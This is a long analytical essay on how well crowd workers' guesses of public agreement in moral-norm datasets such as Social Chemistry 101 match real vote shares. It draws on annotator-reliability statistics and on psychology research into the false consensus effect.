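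Replacing the abortion rule with one about patience, which three workers also label 3, 3 and 4, leaves the disagreement within each rule unchanged but lowers *D*ₑ to 8/15 and alpha to −0.25. Alpha therefore depends on how much the labels differ between rules as well as on how much the workers disagree within each rule.

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* reports an alpha of −0.032 among the human annotators for the 400 rules, and treats negative values as disagreement beyond chance. Taken at face value, this alpha means that knowing which rule a worker was reading wouldn't help predict the guess. But the rules include both "It is good to be patient" and "It's okay to have an abortion", and it is very hard to believe that workers gave them the same spread of guesses.

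The reported alpha of −0.032 is also too low to be an ordinary alpha calculated from fifty complete labels per rule. When every rule has *m* labels, alpha is lowest if all the rules have an identical spread of labels. With hundreds of rules, that minimum is very close to −1/(*m* − 1), which is −0.020 for fifty labels. Many missing labels or a wrongly arranged table could produce the lower figure, but there is no sign of either in the paper. Anyone citing the figure as evidence that guesses are random should probably recalculate it from the public file first.

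A recalculation should also state how it treats answers that are close but not identical, which the paper's formula doesn't specify. It could count "common belief" against "universal" as complete disagreement, just like "almost no one" against "universal", or as a small difference, as in the example above. Since workers put 85% of all labelled rules in the top two answers, this choice could change alpha a lot.

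### Rules chosen because workers disagreed

Even a correctly calculated alpha for these 400 rules might not apply to the rest of the dataset. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), who prepared two datasets from Social Chemistry 101 for *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, write in an appendix that five annotators initially disagreed strongly on these rules, and that each rule then received fifty more labels.

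Choosing rules this way lowers alpha in two ways. It favours rules on which workers' guesses are spread out, which raises *D*ₒ. It also tends to leave out the rules that everyone puts at the top of the scale, so the remaining rules resemble one another more, which lowers *D*ₑ.

The second effect can be large on its own. Suppose the rules' average guesses have a standard deviation of 0.7 steps across the whole dataset, and individual workers' guesses vary around each average with the same standard deviation. Alpha, calculated with squared differences, is then about 0.5, because half of the variance comes from differences between rules. If a researcher picks a subset in which the averages have half that standard deviation, alpha falls to about 0.2, even though the workers are just as consistent.

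Some of the rules will also have been selected by chance. With only five guesses, a rule can look divisive because two workers misread it. The fifty later labels should therefore be less scattered than the first five, though still more scattered than labels on a typical rule.

The selection may not have happened as Lowmanstone and colleagues describe. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* describes the same 400 rules but mentions only that 100 come from each source. "It is good to be patient" also seems an odd choice for a collection of highly controversial rules, although five workers could have split between "common belief" and "universal".

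Lowmanstone and colleagues' statement in the same appendix that the fifty-label and five-label subsets don't share annotators also looks wrong. They count 100 workers in one subset and 102 in the other, so if all of them came from the pool of 137 vetted workers, at least 65 must have labelled both. Perhaps the statement only means that the prepared files don't match workers' identities across the two subsets.

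The claim about selection is easy to test because, according to the appendix, the 400 rules also came from those with five original labels. If researchers picked them for disagreement, the original labels on these rules should vary clearly more than those on the other five-label rules.

### Five guesses per rule

The five-label subset is better for measuring reliability. After merging duplicates, Lowmanstone and colleagues had 7,861 rules with five labels each, or roughly 385 labels per worker. They took this subset from extra annotations of the rules that Social Chemistry 101 sets aside for developing and testing models. Nothing in their description suggests that anyone chose this larger set for disagreement, so its alpha should be closer to the reliability of the whole dataset.

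Researchers have mostly used repeated labels like these to study disagreement itself. *SChem_Disagreement*, by Wan, Kim and Kang, is a public version of Social Chemistry 101 that pairs each text with a label for how much its annotators disagreed. The labels come from the work behind *Everyone's Voice Matters*, which used the anticipated-agreement answers. They therefore mark rules on which workers guessed differently about the public, and these aren't necessarily the rules that divide the public. For example, if five workers all know that abortion splits the country and choose "controversial", their disagreement is zero.

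Lowmanstone and colleagues tested a possible alternative to collecting repeated labels: 15 algorithms that predict particular annotators' missing labels, mostly by learning from the labels those annotators and others gave. Across 46 datasets, the algorithms were less accurate for annotators who often disagreed with others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added 0.025 to the squared error, measured as a fraction of the squared length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 4, that would be 0.4 squared steps. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference.

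If the Social Chemistry workers follow this pattern, predicted guesses are least accurate for the people whose guesses are most unusual. Many of the algorithms will probably pull these predictions toward other workers' answers, making the group look more consistent than it is. Predicted labels are therefore a bad way to estimate reliability, though they may be useful for other purposes.

### Three raters in the Moral Integrity Corpus

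For the secondary ratings, which came from three new workers per rule, Ziems and colleagues report *intraclass correlations*, which measure the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between rules. These range from 0.42 to 0.72 across the four attributes, including global consensus. But a table elsewhere in the paper, which compares classifiers with humans, gives human correlations of only 0.17 for consensus and 0.30 for the severity of breaking a rule.

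These numbers seem to conflict, but both can be right if the first describes an average of three ratings and the second a single rating. Think of each rating as the rule's average guess across all workers plus one worker's deviation from it. Let *r* be the correlation between two single ratings of the same rule, which is the share of variance that comes from the rules. Averaging *k* ratings leaves the differences between rules unchanged but divides the variance of the deviations by *k*. The reliability of the average is then

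$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

which psychologists call the Spearman–Brown formula. With *r* = 0.17 and three raters, it gives 0.38, not far from the reported minimum of 0.42.

Reliability also limits validity. A worker's deviation from the average guess is noise, which can't be correlated with the vote share if workers get their rules at random. So the correlation between ratings and vote shares can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, even if the average guess of all possible workers follows the vote share perfectly. The table shows this limit, assuming that 0.17 is correct for two randomly chosen workers.

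| Ratings averaged per rule | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with vote share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

In the best case, a correlation of 0.41 would explain about 17% of the variation in vote shares. With fifty guesses per rule, random deviations matter little, so the guesses' accuracy depends almost entirely on whether workers share the same misconceptions.

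However, the 0.17 may compare new raters with the workers who wrote the rules, rather than two interchangeable workers, because the classifiers in that table try to reproduce the Corpus's existing labels. The writers probably judge their own rules' popularity differently than other people do, and if they overestimate some rules more than others, the correlation will be lower than it would be between two outsiders.

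Ziems and colleagues also found a lower Krippendorff's alpha for consensus and severity than for the other attributes, and suggest, plausibly, that workers calibrate their answers differently on five-point scales. Two workers with the same beliefs about the public could still give different labels throughout if one saves "all" for rules like the one against murder and the other uses it for any rule they have never heard anybody dispute.

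Guesses can correlate weakly and still be close in percentage points. For consensus, the mean squared difference between human annotators' guesses is 1.18, so they typically differed by about 1.1 steps if the table uses the original five-step scale. A step from "all" to "most" is around 15 percentage points, and a step from "most" to "controversial" is around 30.

Most labels are also close together. Ziems and colleagues found so few rules labelled "nobody", "rare" or "controversial" that they merged the three into one class before training classifiers. If nearly every rule is labelled either "most" or "all", two workers' labels can be within 15 points on nearly every rule and still have a correlation close to zero. The labels may then be adequate evidence that most rules are popular, but they are poor evidence of which rules are more popular.

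### Votes on 300 contested actions

In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) collected 11,294 judgements on 300 actions from Social Chemistry 101, or about 38 per action. The judgements came from 612 volunteers on LabintheWild, a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves rather than for money. The volunteers gave their own opinion of each action, from "very bad" to "very good". Their ratings are therefore close to votes, although they rated actions such as "telling a woman what to do" rather than complete rules.

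Santy and colleagues wanted to know whose values the dataset matches. They sorted participants by the country where they had lived longest, averaged each group's ratings of each action, and correlated these averages with the dataset's own labels for how good or bad the actions are. Some of the results were:

| Country group | Ratings | Correlation with the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 |
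| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 |
| Latin American | 281 | 0.45 |

The dataset fits people from English-speaking countries well, as expected given who wrote and labelled the rules. But the differences between groups are less certain than they look. The Latin American figure is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its published p-value implies that it rests on only about 55 actions, which would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.65. When Santy and colleagues grouped people by current residence instead, the Latin American correlation was 0.54 and significant, with even fewer ratings. The group also, oddly, includes the Philippines.

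Averages from a few people are noisier than averages from dozens, which lowers the smaller groups' correlations. The English-speaking group supplied about 28 ratings per action, so noise has little effect on its correlation. Sample size therefore explains part of the gap between 0.76 and 0.45, though probably not all of it. The Confucian and Baltic groups reached correlations similar to the English-speaking group's despite their small numbers.

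These correlations use the judgement label, so they don't test the agreement label. Workers had mostly transcribed the judgement from the rule, so a high correlation means that people tend to like the actions that the rules describe as good and dislike those described as bad. Santy and colleagues sampled 300 actions, spread equally over the types of moral concern, and all of them were labelled "controversial (~50%)". The agreement label therefore had the same value for every action and couldn't have been correlated with people's responses.

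Participants agreed with one another fairly well about these supposedly controversial actions, with an alpha of 0.51 among people from English-speaking countries. This doesn't show that the actions are uncontroversial, because alpha could be about that high even if people split evenly on every action. Suppose that for half of the actions, 50% of people say "bad" and 50% say "okay", while for the other half, 50% say "good" and 50% say "okay". If the answers are coded as −1, 0 and +1, the variance within each action is 0.25 and the variance between the actions' averages is also 0.25, so alpha is about 0.5. Whether the "controversial" label is accurate depends on how people split on each action.

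### How to compare the guesses with votes

Neither the repeated guesses nor the published correlations compare the agreement label with a vote share. A first comparison would need no new data if the individual ratings behind *NLPositionality* are available. Santy and colleagues maintain a public repository for the project, and Social Chemistry 101 lists the action in each rule alongside its agreement label, so a researcher could match the 300 actions to their rules by text. The researcher would need the original Social Chemistry 101 dataset, because the processed version from Wan and colleagues covers disagreement between annotators rather than their guesses.

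The next step is to turn ratings into votes. For a rule that an action is rude or wrong, "bad" and "very bad" count as agreement and the other answers don't. If 20 of 28 English-speaking participants call loud noises at night bad or very bad, the vote share for the blender rule is 71%. Rules that something is okay are harder to score. Someone who rates recreational drugs "good" presumably agrees that trying them is okay, so all answers from "okay" upward should probably count. The researcher should make these choices before looking at the results, since they could change the vote shares as much as the answer options did in the divorce polls.

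If the labels are accurate, the vote shares should cluster around 50%. They will still vary, partly because a share based on 28 votes has a standard error of about 9 points. Even if every action truly divided people evenly, about 95% of the shares would fall between 31% and 69%, so only a wider spread would show real differences between actions with the same label. For example, if the counted shares had a standard deviation of 20 points, subtracting the sampling variance would leave a standard deviation of about 18 points for the true shares.

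Workers also had to choose the nearest available answer, so "~50%" is correct for any level of agreement from about 38% to 62%. The most useful result would be an estimate of how many of the 300 actions fall within that range, above it, and below it. Errors mostly in one direction would show that workers overestimate or underestimate how many people agree with contested rules.

The volunteers may be an unusual sample, since they chose to take a test advertised as "Could you live with an AI and its morals?" After each answer, they saw how an AI and other people from their country had rated the same action, which could have influenced their later ratings. Comparing the labels with these votes would still be informative if the labels had large errors. If 100 of the 300 "controversial" actions turned out to have over 80% support, an unusual sample probably couldn't explain the difference.

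This comparison covers only one of the five answers, so it can't show whether vote shares rise as the guesses do. That requires new votes on rules from across the scale. The five-label subset is the natural source because each of its rules already has several guesses. A random sample would be wasteful, since about 425 of 500 rules would have labels in the top two answers and perhaps two would be labelled "almost no one". It would be better to sort the rules by average guess, take equal numbers from each part of the range, and weight the results to describe the whole dataset.

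For each rule, fifty respondents would say only whether they agree with it. The researcher could then compare the vote share with each of the five guesses separately, to see how accurate the usual single label is, and with their average, to see how much repetition helps. The researcher would again need to subtract the sampling error of the votes, which would otherwise be counted as error in the guesses.

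Timing would matter for a few rules. Workers labelled Social Chemistry 101 between November 2019 and May 2020, so they guessed agreement with "It's good to work at home" just before the pandemic or in its first months. A vote taken today could differ widely from their guesses even if every worker guessed correctly at the time. This is much less of a worry for rules about blenders and patience, but the researcher should set aside any rule on a topic where opinion has obviously changed.

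It would also help to collect votes from two groups, a representative sample of US adults and a sample of crowd workers like those who made the guesses. Since the agreement question named no group, a mismatch with the national vote could mean that the workers guessed badly or that they had a different group in mind. If the guesses match the crowd workers' votes much more closely than the national vote, the workers were probably judging the public by people like themselves.

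## Psychology experiments on the false consensus effect

If workers judge the public by people like themselves, two workers who disagree about a rule should also give different estimates of how many people accept it. In 1931, Katz and Allport reported a similar pattern in students. Those who admitted to more cheating in exams also expected more cheating from other students.

### Speeding fines and sandwich boards

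Ross, Greene and House named the effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). In the first of their four studies, 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two options. They estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then gave their own choice. In one story, a driver who was speeding notices several mistakes on the ticket and can either pay a $20 fine or contest it in court.

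| First option in the story | Students who chose it | Average estimate by those who chose it | Average estimate by those who didn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Let a supermarket use a filmed comment in an advert | 66% | 76% | 57% |
| Write term papers alone, not in groups | 80% | 67% | 46% |
| Pay the speeding fine | 46% | 72% | 52% |
| Vote against money for space exploration | 40% | 48% | 39% |

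In every story, students who chose an option thought it was more popular than the other students did. The gap averaged 17 percentage points.

People who show this effect don't always overestimate support for their own view. Students who preferred to write alone estimated that 67% shared their preference, when 80% did. Students with the opposite preference underestimated that share by more. In the speeding story, both groups overestimated how many would pay. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, define the effect as overestimating how many others share one's beliefs. This definition is common, but it goes further than Ross and colleagues did.

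In the best-known of the four studies, an experimenter asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated how many others would agree. Sixty percent agreed. Averaged over the two signs, those who agreed estimated 62% and those who refused estimated 33%. The gap was 40 points for "Repent" and 17 or 18 for "Eat at Joe's". Another 104 students only imagined the request. Among them, those who said they would agree estimated 61% on average, and those who said they would refuse estimated 30%. So the effect doesn't seem to need a real decision, which matters here because annotators only read a sentence.

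The effect varies a lot between topics. When Ross and colleagues asked another 80 students about themselves and about "college students in general", the gap went in the expected direction on 32 of 34 items. It was 24 points for supporting women's liberation, 15 for preferring brown bread to white, and −1 for attending a religious service once a month. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a large replication project, later repeated a test from Ross and colleagues and found the effect again.

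A meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues (1985) combined 115 tests from 23 studies. Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, give the meta-analysis's average result as a correlation of 0.31 between people's own position and their estimates. If the two groups holding opposite positions are equal in size, their average estimates differ by about 0.65 standard deviations. That is about 13 points if estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, which is my assumption.

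*The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) reports that the meta-analysis also found smaller effects when people judged many items, when the population was broad, and when people gave their own answer before making the estimate. The first two conditions apply to annotators, who label hundreds of rules and guess about "people" in general, so 13 points may be somewhat too high for them.

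### One's own view as evidence

Calling this effect "false" assumes that the gap is a mistake. Dawes (1989) objected that a person's own view is evidence about other people, just as the view of any other randomly chosen member of the group would be, so ignoring it would discard data.

Suppose someone has no idea what share *p* of a group agrees with the blender rule, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The person then consults their own opinion, and treats it as one random draw from the group. If they agree with the rule, high values of *p* become more plausible, in proportion to *p* itself. The new probability density is 2*p*, and the expected share is

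$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p \, dp = \frac{2}{3}$$

If they disagree with the rule, the density is 2(1 − *p*) and the expected share is 1/3. After *n* observations, *k* of them in favour, the expected share is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Two rational people who hold opposite opinions and know nothing else should therefore differ by 33 points in their estimates of how common each opinion is, slightly more than the 29-point difference between the two groups of students in the sandwich-board study.

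Most people know something about the public, though, and the more they know, the less their own opinion should matter. Suppose that before consulting their own view, a person expects a share of *m*, and their uncertainty about the share has variance *V*. Agreeing with the rule should raise the estimate to *m* + *V*/*m*, and disagreeing should lower it to *m* − *V*/(1 − *m*). The rational gap between the two is

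$$\frac{V}{m(1-m)}$$

A uniform prior has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, which again gives a gap of 1/3. But if a person expects 50% with a standard deviation of only 10 points, the rational gap is just 4 points. The 17-point average from the four stories would be about right for people whose uncertainty has a standard deviation of 21 points, too small for people who know less, and too large for people who know more. Since Ross and colleagues didn't measure what the students knew beforehand, the gaps they found can't show that anyone reasoned badly.

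Rational estimates can still be very inaccurate. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, describes a world with two equally likely states, one in which most people are inclined towards option A and one in which most are inclined towards option B. If 80% of people share the prevailing inclination, a person inclined towards A should expect a random other person to choose A with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a person inclined towards B should expect 0.32. If A is the majority choice, the majority's estimates are 12 points too low and the minority's are 48 points too low, though nobody has made an error of reasoning. Dawes's defence therefore gives little support for using guesses in place of vote shares.

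### Testing for an excess

Krueger and Clement tested whether people project more than is rational. Psychologists use *projection* to mean using one's own view to estimate other people's. The test compares each person's errors across many items. Someone who gives their own view the right weight will still make errors, but over many items those errors shouldn't lean towards their own answers. A person who consistently overestimates support for the statements they agree with, relative to the ones they reject, is projecting too much.

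In the first experiment, 122 students at Brown University agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and estimated how many people in general would agree. The inventory's manual gave the actual percentages. On average, students' agreement with a statement correlated 0.35 with their estimates and 0.16 with their errors (estimate minus actual percentage), so they projected their own answers onto others too much.

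The published correlations and standard deviations can be roughly converted into percentage points. The statements that a typical student agreed with had about 6 points more actual support than those the student rejected, but the student's estimates for the two differed by about 14 points, an excess of around 8. About half of this excess may have arisen because Brown undergraduates are less typical of the country than a randomly chosen adult and didn't allow for it. Actual agreement with the statements had a standard deviation of 16 points, so by the formula above, a gap of about 10 points would have been justified for a randomly chosen adult.

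Teaching students about the bias and giving them feedback did little to reduce it. Some students read an explanation of the bias before estimating, some saw the correct percentage after each estimate, and some got both. The gap between the estimates of those who agreed and those who disagreed was 13 points among students who got neither and 9 points among students who got both, a difference that was not statistically significant.

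The second experiment tested whether people give their own view the same weight as anyone else's. Ninety-seven students responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", estimated how many people would agree, and then saw the response of one other student, supposedly picked at random. Their own answer made a difference of 21 points to their final estimates, while the other student's made a difference of less than 10. Students who agreed and saw someone disagree estimated that 59% of people would agree, while those who disagreed and saw someone agree estimated 47%. If students had given both answers equal weight, these two estimates would have been the same.

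A third experiment casts doubt on whether people follow Dawes's reasoning, even when their answers fit it. Krueger and Clement asked students to imagine drawing one blue chip from an urn of unknown composition. Three quarters estimated that 50% of the chips were blue, though the rational answer is 67%. Other students read about the sandwich-board study and imagined meeting 20 of its participants by chance, all of whom had agreed to wear the sign. Students who would have worn it estimated overall agreement at 67%, and those who would have refused estimated it at 52%. Given that much evidence about others, the gap should have been about 4 points rather than 15. Still, 52% is such a low estimate after 20 out of 20 people said yes that I wonder how seriously some students took the scenario.

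### Paying people and telling them what others chose

Economists tend to distrust experiments that rely on invented information and don't reward accuracy. *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2001) avoided both problems. Participants, in groups of sixteen, made 16 choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or wait a month for 10% more. In half of the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected participants and then earned money for accurately estimating those of the remaining eleven. They gave their own choice less weight than the choices they had seen, which is the opposite of a false consensus effect. In rounds without this information, the experiment couldn't show whether participants gave their own choice too much weight.

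The follow-up, Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, shows how fragile this result is. Participants played in groups of four and started with €10 each. Anyone could start a lottery that took €2 from every member of the group and gave €10 to one of them at random. Everyone then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had started a lottery, and earned €15 if they were exactly right. There were three versions:

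- Some participants were asked for an estimate before they learned anything about the others. Those who had started a lottery expected on average 74% of their own group's other members to have done the same, compared with 41% among those who hadn't. I calculated these averages from the individual answers, and the gap of 33 points is exactly what Dawes's uniform prior predicts.
- Some learned how many lotteries their group had started. In seven of the nine groups whose members had made different choices, those who started a lottery then gave *lower* estimates for the other groups than those who didn't, and the average difference across the nine was about 12 points.
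- Some learned only their own payoff, from which they could work out the same number. For example, someone who started a lottery and finished with €16 could infer that the group had started two. In all ten mixed groups, those who started a lottery gave higher estimates, by 31 points on average.

People in the last version seem to have ignored the information hidden in their payoff, so their gap was about what is rational for someone with no information. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the problem is a failure to process information, not egocentrism.

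This seems to conflict with the Brown result, where students saw another person's answer on a screen and still gave it less than half the weight of their own. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell why. They differed in whether they paid for accuracy and in whether they showed one person's choice or several, and a choice about a lottery is less personal than a statement about being hurt by criticism. Annotators' behavior is easier to predict, because the agreement questions in Social Chemistry 101 and the Moral Integrity Corpus don't include anyone else's votes. Even if people can use such information well, annotators can't use it here because they don't have it.

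### When projection makes guesses better

People sometimes project their own attitudes onto others too much and sometimes too little, and both errors make their predictions less accurate. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average fellow graduate student, or their own spouse. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. But 63% of those predicting consumers projected too much, compared with 16% of those predicting fellow students and 24% of those predicting spouses.

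Even people who overestimated how many others shared their views could often have guessed more accurately by relying on those views more, because they were bad at finding and using other information about the people whose views they were estimating. Similarly, Krueger and Clement found that students' estimates correlated only weakly with the actual percentages, and that the correlation disappeared once they statistically controlled for the students' own answers. So telling annotators to ignore their own opinions could easily make their guesses worse.

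Projection is more accurate the more the guesser resembles the group. An American crowd worker guessing what other crowd workers think is roughly like Hoch's students predicting their classmates. When the same worker guesses about the whole world, as in the Moral Integrity Corpus, the task is closer to those students predicting the average consumer, and the guesses are probably even less accurate.

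### Effect sizes on moral questions

Most of these experiments concern preferences, habits and personality, so applying them to moral rules requires some extrapolation. The item closest to a moral rule in the 1977 studies is support for women's liberation, which had a gap of 24 points. Choi and Cha repeated a version of this item with 70 European American and 53 Korean students. Among the Americans, supporters estimated that 73% of students were also supporters, while opponents estimated 27%. This 46-point gap was by far the largest across their 13 items, where the average was 17 points. The gap among the Koreans on the same item was 14 points.

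The American figure is very weak evidence that moral and political values produce unusually large effects, because the published test statistic and effect size together imply that only about two of the 70 students were opponents. The older figure of 24 points is probably a better guide, though it comes from one question put to 80 students half a century ago.

Judgements of moral character show no sign that people project their own traits onto others more strongly than in other judgements. *The Illusion of Moral Superiority* reports that for each extra point people gave themselves on moral traits, they gave others 0.25 points more, compared with 0.23 for traits like competence and 0.30 for sociability. Self-ratings were also more alike on moral traits than on the others, which would have justified stronger projection. The study measured ratings of people's traits, and projection could differ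 for the moral rules they accept.

*Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* (Purcell and Bonnefon, 2023) found what looks like the reverse of false consensus. Participants were sorted into 16 moral profiles according to whether they scored high or low on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. They then saw a bar chart of how common each profile was, with the profiles unlabelled, and guessed which bar was theirs. In a study of 495 people, 88% underestimated how common their own profile was, and paying for correct guesses in a second study didn't remove the tendency.

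I don't think this contradicts the other results. Most people belong to common profiles, by definition, so even people guessing at random would usually pick a bar that is too low. A profile also combines four positions. Someone who believes that 60% of people share each position, and that the positions are independent, should conclude that only 13% share all four (0.6⁴). People can therefore overestimate support for each of their moral views and still feel that their morality as a whole is unusual. For a dataset of single rules, the relevant estimates are those for individual views.

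It is harder to tell whether strong moral conviction enlarges the effect. *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, a review of studies on whether ordinary people think moral claims are objectively true, reports that people tend to see a moral statement as more objective the more strongly they agree with it and the more widely they believe their society accepts it. This would fit with convinced people expecting more agreement, since someone who thinks a rule is a fact might expect others to recognize it. But conviction and expected agreement could each correlate with perceived objectivity without correlating with each other, and neither result compares the estimates of people who accept a rule with those of people who reject it. A direct test would make that comparison, record how strongly people hold their own judgement, and check whether the gap between the two groups' estimates grows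 with conviction on both sides.

### What could cause it in an annotator

Ross and colleagues suggested several causes, and some apply to a worker reading a one-line rule much better than others.

The best explanation for the effect is probably that people interpret the question differently. "It's rude to make loud noises while others are sleeping" leaves out how loud the noise is, how thick the walls are and whether anyone had a choice. A worker who imagines a blender in a shared flat will condemn the noise and expect others to condemn it too, while one who imagines a crying baby will do neither. Both may be right about the case they have in mind. Psychologists call this *differential construal*. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports larger effects for items that leave more room for interpretation, including in an experiment that varied how specific the questions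 were. If this is the main cause in moral datasets, the effect should shrink as rules become more specific, and the remedy is to write more specific rules rather than to find better annotators.

*Selective exposure* means that people mostly know others who resemble them. It surely applies to annotators, but the experiments here provide little evidence of how much it contributes to the false consensus effect. Krueger and Clement argue that it can't be the main cause, because their students kept projecting after seeing the correct percentages. But knowing the percentage for one statement didn't help students estimate the next, so this feedback couldn't have corrected a skewed picture of the public. The lottery game is better evidence that the effect can occur without selective exposure, since few participants can have watched their friends play it. Exposure may still matter for questions about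 noise or gambling, because people have heard their friends' opinions on these for years.

A worker's own reaction to a rule is also more *salient* than other people's: it comes to mind first and most easily. The lottery game supports this explanation, because the same information about others removed the effect when it was obvious and did nothing when it took a little work to find. The Brown students' estimates are evidence that salience doesn't explain the whole effect. The students had clearly noticed the other student's answer, since they expected that student's estimate to follow it, but they gave it little weight in their own estimates. Salience should matter a lot in a labelling task, because workers move quickly through many rules and have little reason to search their memory for people who would disagree.

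The wording of the alternatives can increase the false consensus effect. *Support Models of Social Projection* (2016) identifies two causes of projection: people think of more evidence for the option they prefer, and they underestimate the other options when a question groups them together. Listing those options separately substantially reduced the effect. The agreement questions group together every response except agreement. A worker who finds early blending rude might give a lower estimate of agreement if the form separately listed people who think it's fine, people who think it depends on the flat, and people who don't consider it a moral matter.

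Wanting to seem normal is a less convincing explanation for the false consensus effect among anonymous workers. If people inflated their estimates of agreement to justify themselves, the effect should be larger after they have committed to an answer, but the meta-analysis found the opposite. The motive is a bit more plausible in the Moral Integrity Corpus, where workers rate the popularity of a rule they have just written.

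Finally, people may adopt the views they believe to be common, rather than assume that their own views are common. Krueger and Clement acknowledge this possibility and note that most of the evidence is correlational. They found little sign of such conformity in their sandwich-board scenario, where 43% of those who had first read that 20 others agreed said they would wear the sign, compared with 31% of those who answered beforehand. The difference just missed statistical significance, so the result hardly rules out conformity. For rules of etiquette, conformity is often reasonable. Whether something is rude depends partly on whether other people mind it, so a worker who believes that nobody minds a blender at 5am has a good reason to think it isn't rude.

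## How many votes one guess is worth

A simple model shows how the false consensus effect, whatever its cause, affects the labels and how a guess compares with a count of votes. The model's numbers are illustrative, not estimates from either dataset.

### A model of one guess

Suppose a fraction *p* of a group agrees with a rule, and a worker guesses that share. Write the guess as

$$g = a + bp + cy + \varepsilon$$

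Here *y* is 1 if the worker agrees with the rule and 0 if not. The false consensus effect is *c*, the average difference between the guesses of workers who agree with a rule and those who disagree with it. The coefficient *b* is how much guesses rise with the true share, so it is 0 for workers who have no idea what others think. The constant *a* is the same for every guess, and ε is the worker's remaining error, which averages zero whether or not the worker agrees with the rule.

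In *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017), people's beliefs and their predictions about others depend on the same private evidence, and the beliefs have no direct effect on the predictions. For example, someone who grew up in a flat with thin walls might find it rude to run a blender early in the morning and also have heard many people complain about it.

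If workers are a random sample of the group, a fraction *p* of them agree with the rule, so the average of *y* is *p* and the mean guess is

$$a + (b + c)p$$

This equals *p* for every rule only if *a* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 1. These conditions allow for a false consensus effect. For example, if *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2, supporters of an evenly split rule guess 60% on average and opponents guess 40%, so their errors cancel.

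They don't always cancel. Someone with a uniform prior rationally guesses 2/3 after agreeing with a rule and 1/3 after disagreeing, which gives *a* = 1/3, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1/3. If everyone reasons this way and 90% of people agree with a rule, the mean guess is only 63%.

### Rules rated by their own authors

A guesser who always agrees with the rule has *y* = 1, so the mean guess becomes *a* + *bp* + *c*. Subtracting the mean guess of randomly chosen workers leaves the extra inflation:

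$$c(1 - p)$$

With *c* = 0.2, this is 2 points for a rule with 90% support, 10 points for an evenly split rule and 18 points for a rule with 10% support, so unpopular rules gain the most. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, supporters guess 28% on average for the rule with 10% support and 92% for the rule with 90%, which shrinks the difference between them from 80 points to 64.

This applies to the main labels in the Moral Integrity Corpus, where workers rated rules they had written themselves. Who does the rating hardly matters for "It is wrong to kill your significant other", but it could matter a lot for "It's okay to try recreational drugs".

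Authors may not agree with the rules they write, though. If a fraction *w* of a rule's authors agree with it, the inflation is *c*(*w* − *p*). For a rule that splits the public evenly but has 90% of its authors in favour, that is 8 points instead of 10. The inflation disappears only if a rule's authors agree with it at the same rate as the public, which seems unlikely when each author was free to write a different rule.

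### Converting an error into votes

A share counted from *n* random votes has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Let *e* be the typical error of a guess, meaning its root mean square error: the square root of the average squared difference between guess and true share. Setting *e*² equal to the variance of the count and solving for *n* gives the guess's *vote equivalent*:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

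| Typical error of the guess | Votes if *p* = 0.5 | Votes if *p* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 100 | 36 |
| 10 points | 25 | 9 |
| 20 points | 6 | 2 |
| 30 points | 3 | 1 |

A guess with the same 20-point error is worth fewer votes on the popular rule because a few votes estimate agreement more accurately there. Halving the error makes a guess worth four times as many votes.

The closest precedent comes from elections. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) used US surveys that asked people both how they would vote for president and who they thought would carry their state. Across 345 state races between 1952 and 2008, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the candidate most respondents intended to vote for.

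Rothschild and Wolfers estimated how much one expectation is worth by measuring how sharply the chance that a person expects a Democratic win rises with the Democrat's actual vote share. People answered as if they had polled 11 random voters, including themselves. By the formula above, a poll of that size has a typical error of 15 points in a close race. Because friends tend to vote alike, the data are also consistent with each person drawing on about 20 acquaintances with correlated views.

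That is encouraging for anyone who wants to collect guesses instead of votes, but the number probably doesn't carry over to moral rules. The surveys took place about a month before each election, when many people knew how their friends meant to vote, whereas few people have asked even one friend about blenders.

An informal poll of 11 people that includes the guesser also produces a small false consensus effect. The guesser's own vote is 1 of the 11, so *c* is 1/11, or 9 points, *b* is 10/11, and the mean guess is still correct. In a close race, this alone would give a correlation of 0.25 between people's intentions and their expectations. The correlation across the surveys was 0.42, so counting oneself doesn't seem to explain the whole correlation.

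The vote equivalent can mislead if a researcher calculates it for only one level of support. A worker who answers "50%" to everything makes no error on evenly split rules, so each of their guesses on those rules is worth infinitely many votes. It is better to divide the average of *p*(1 − *p*) across all rules by the average squared error.

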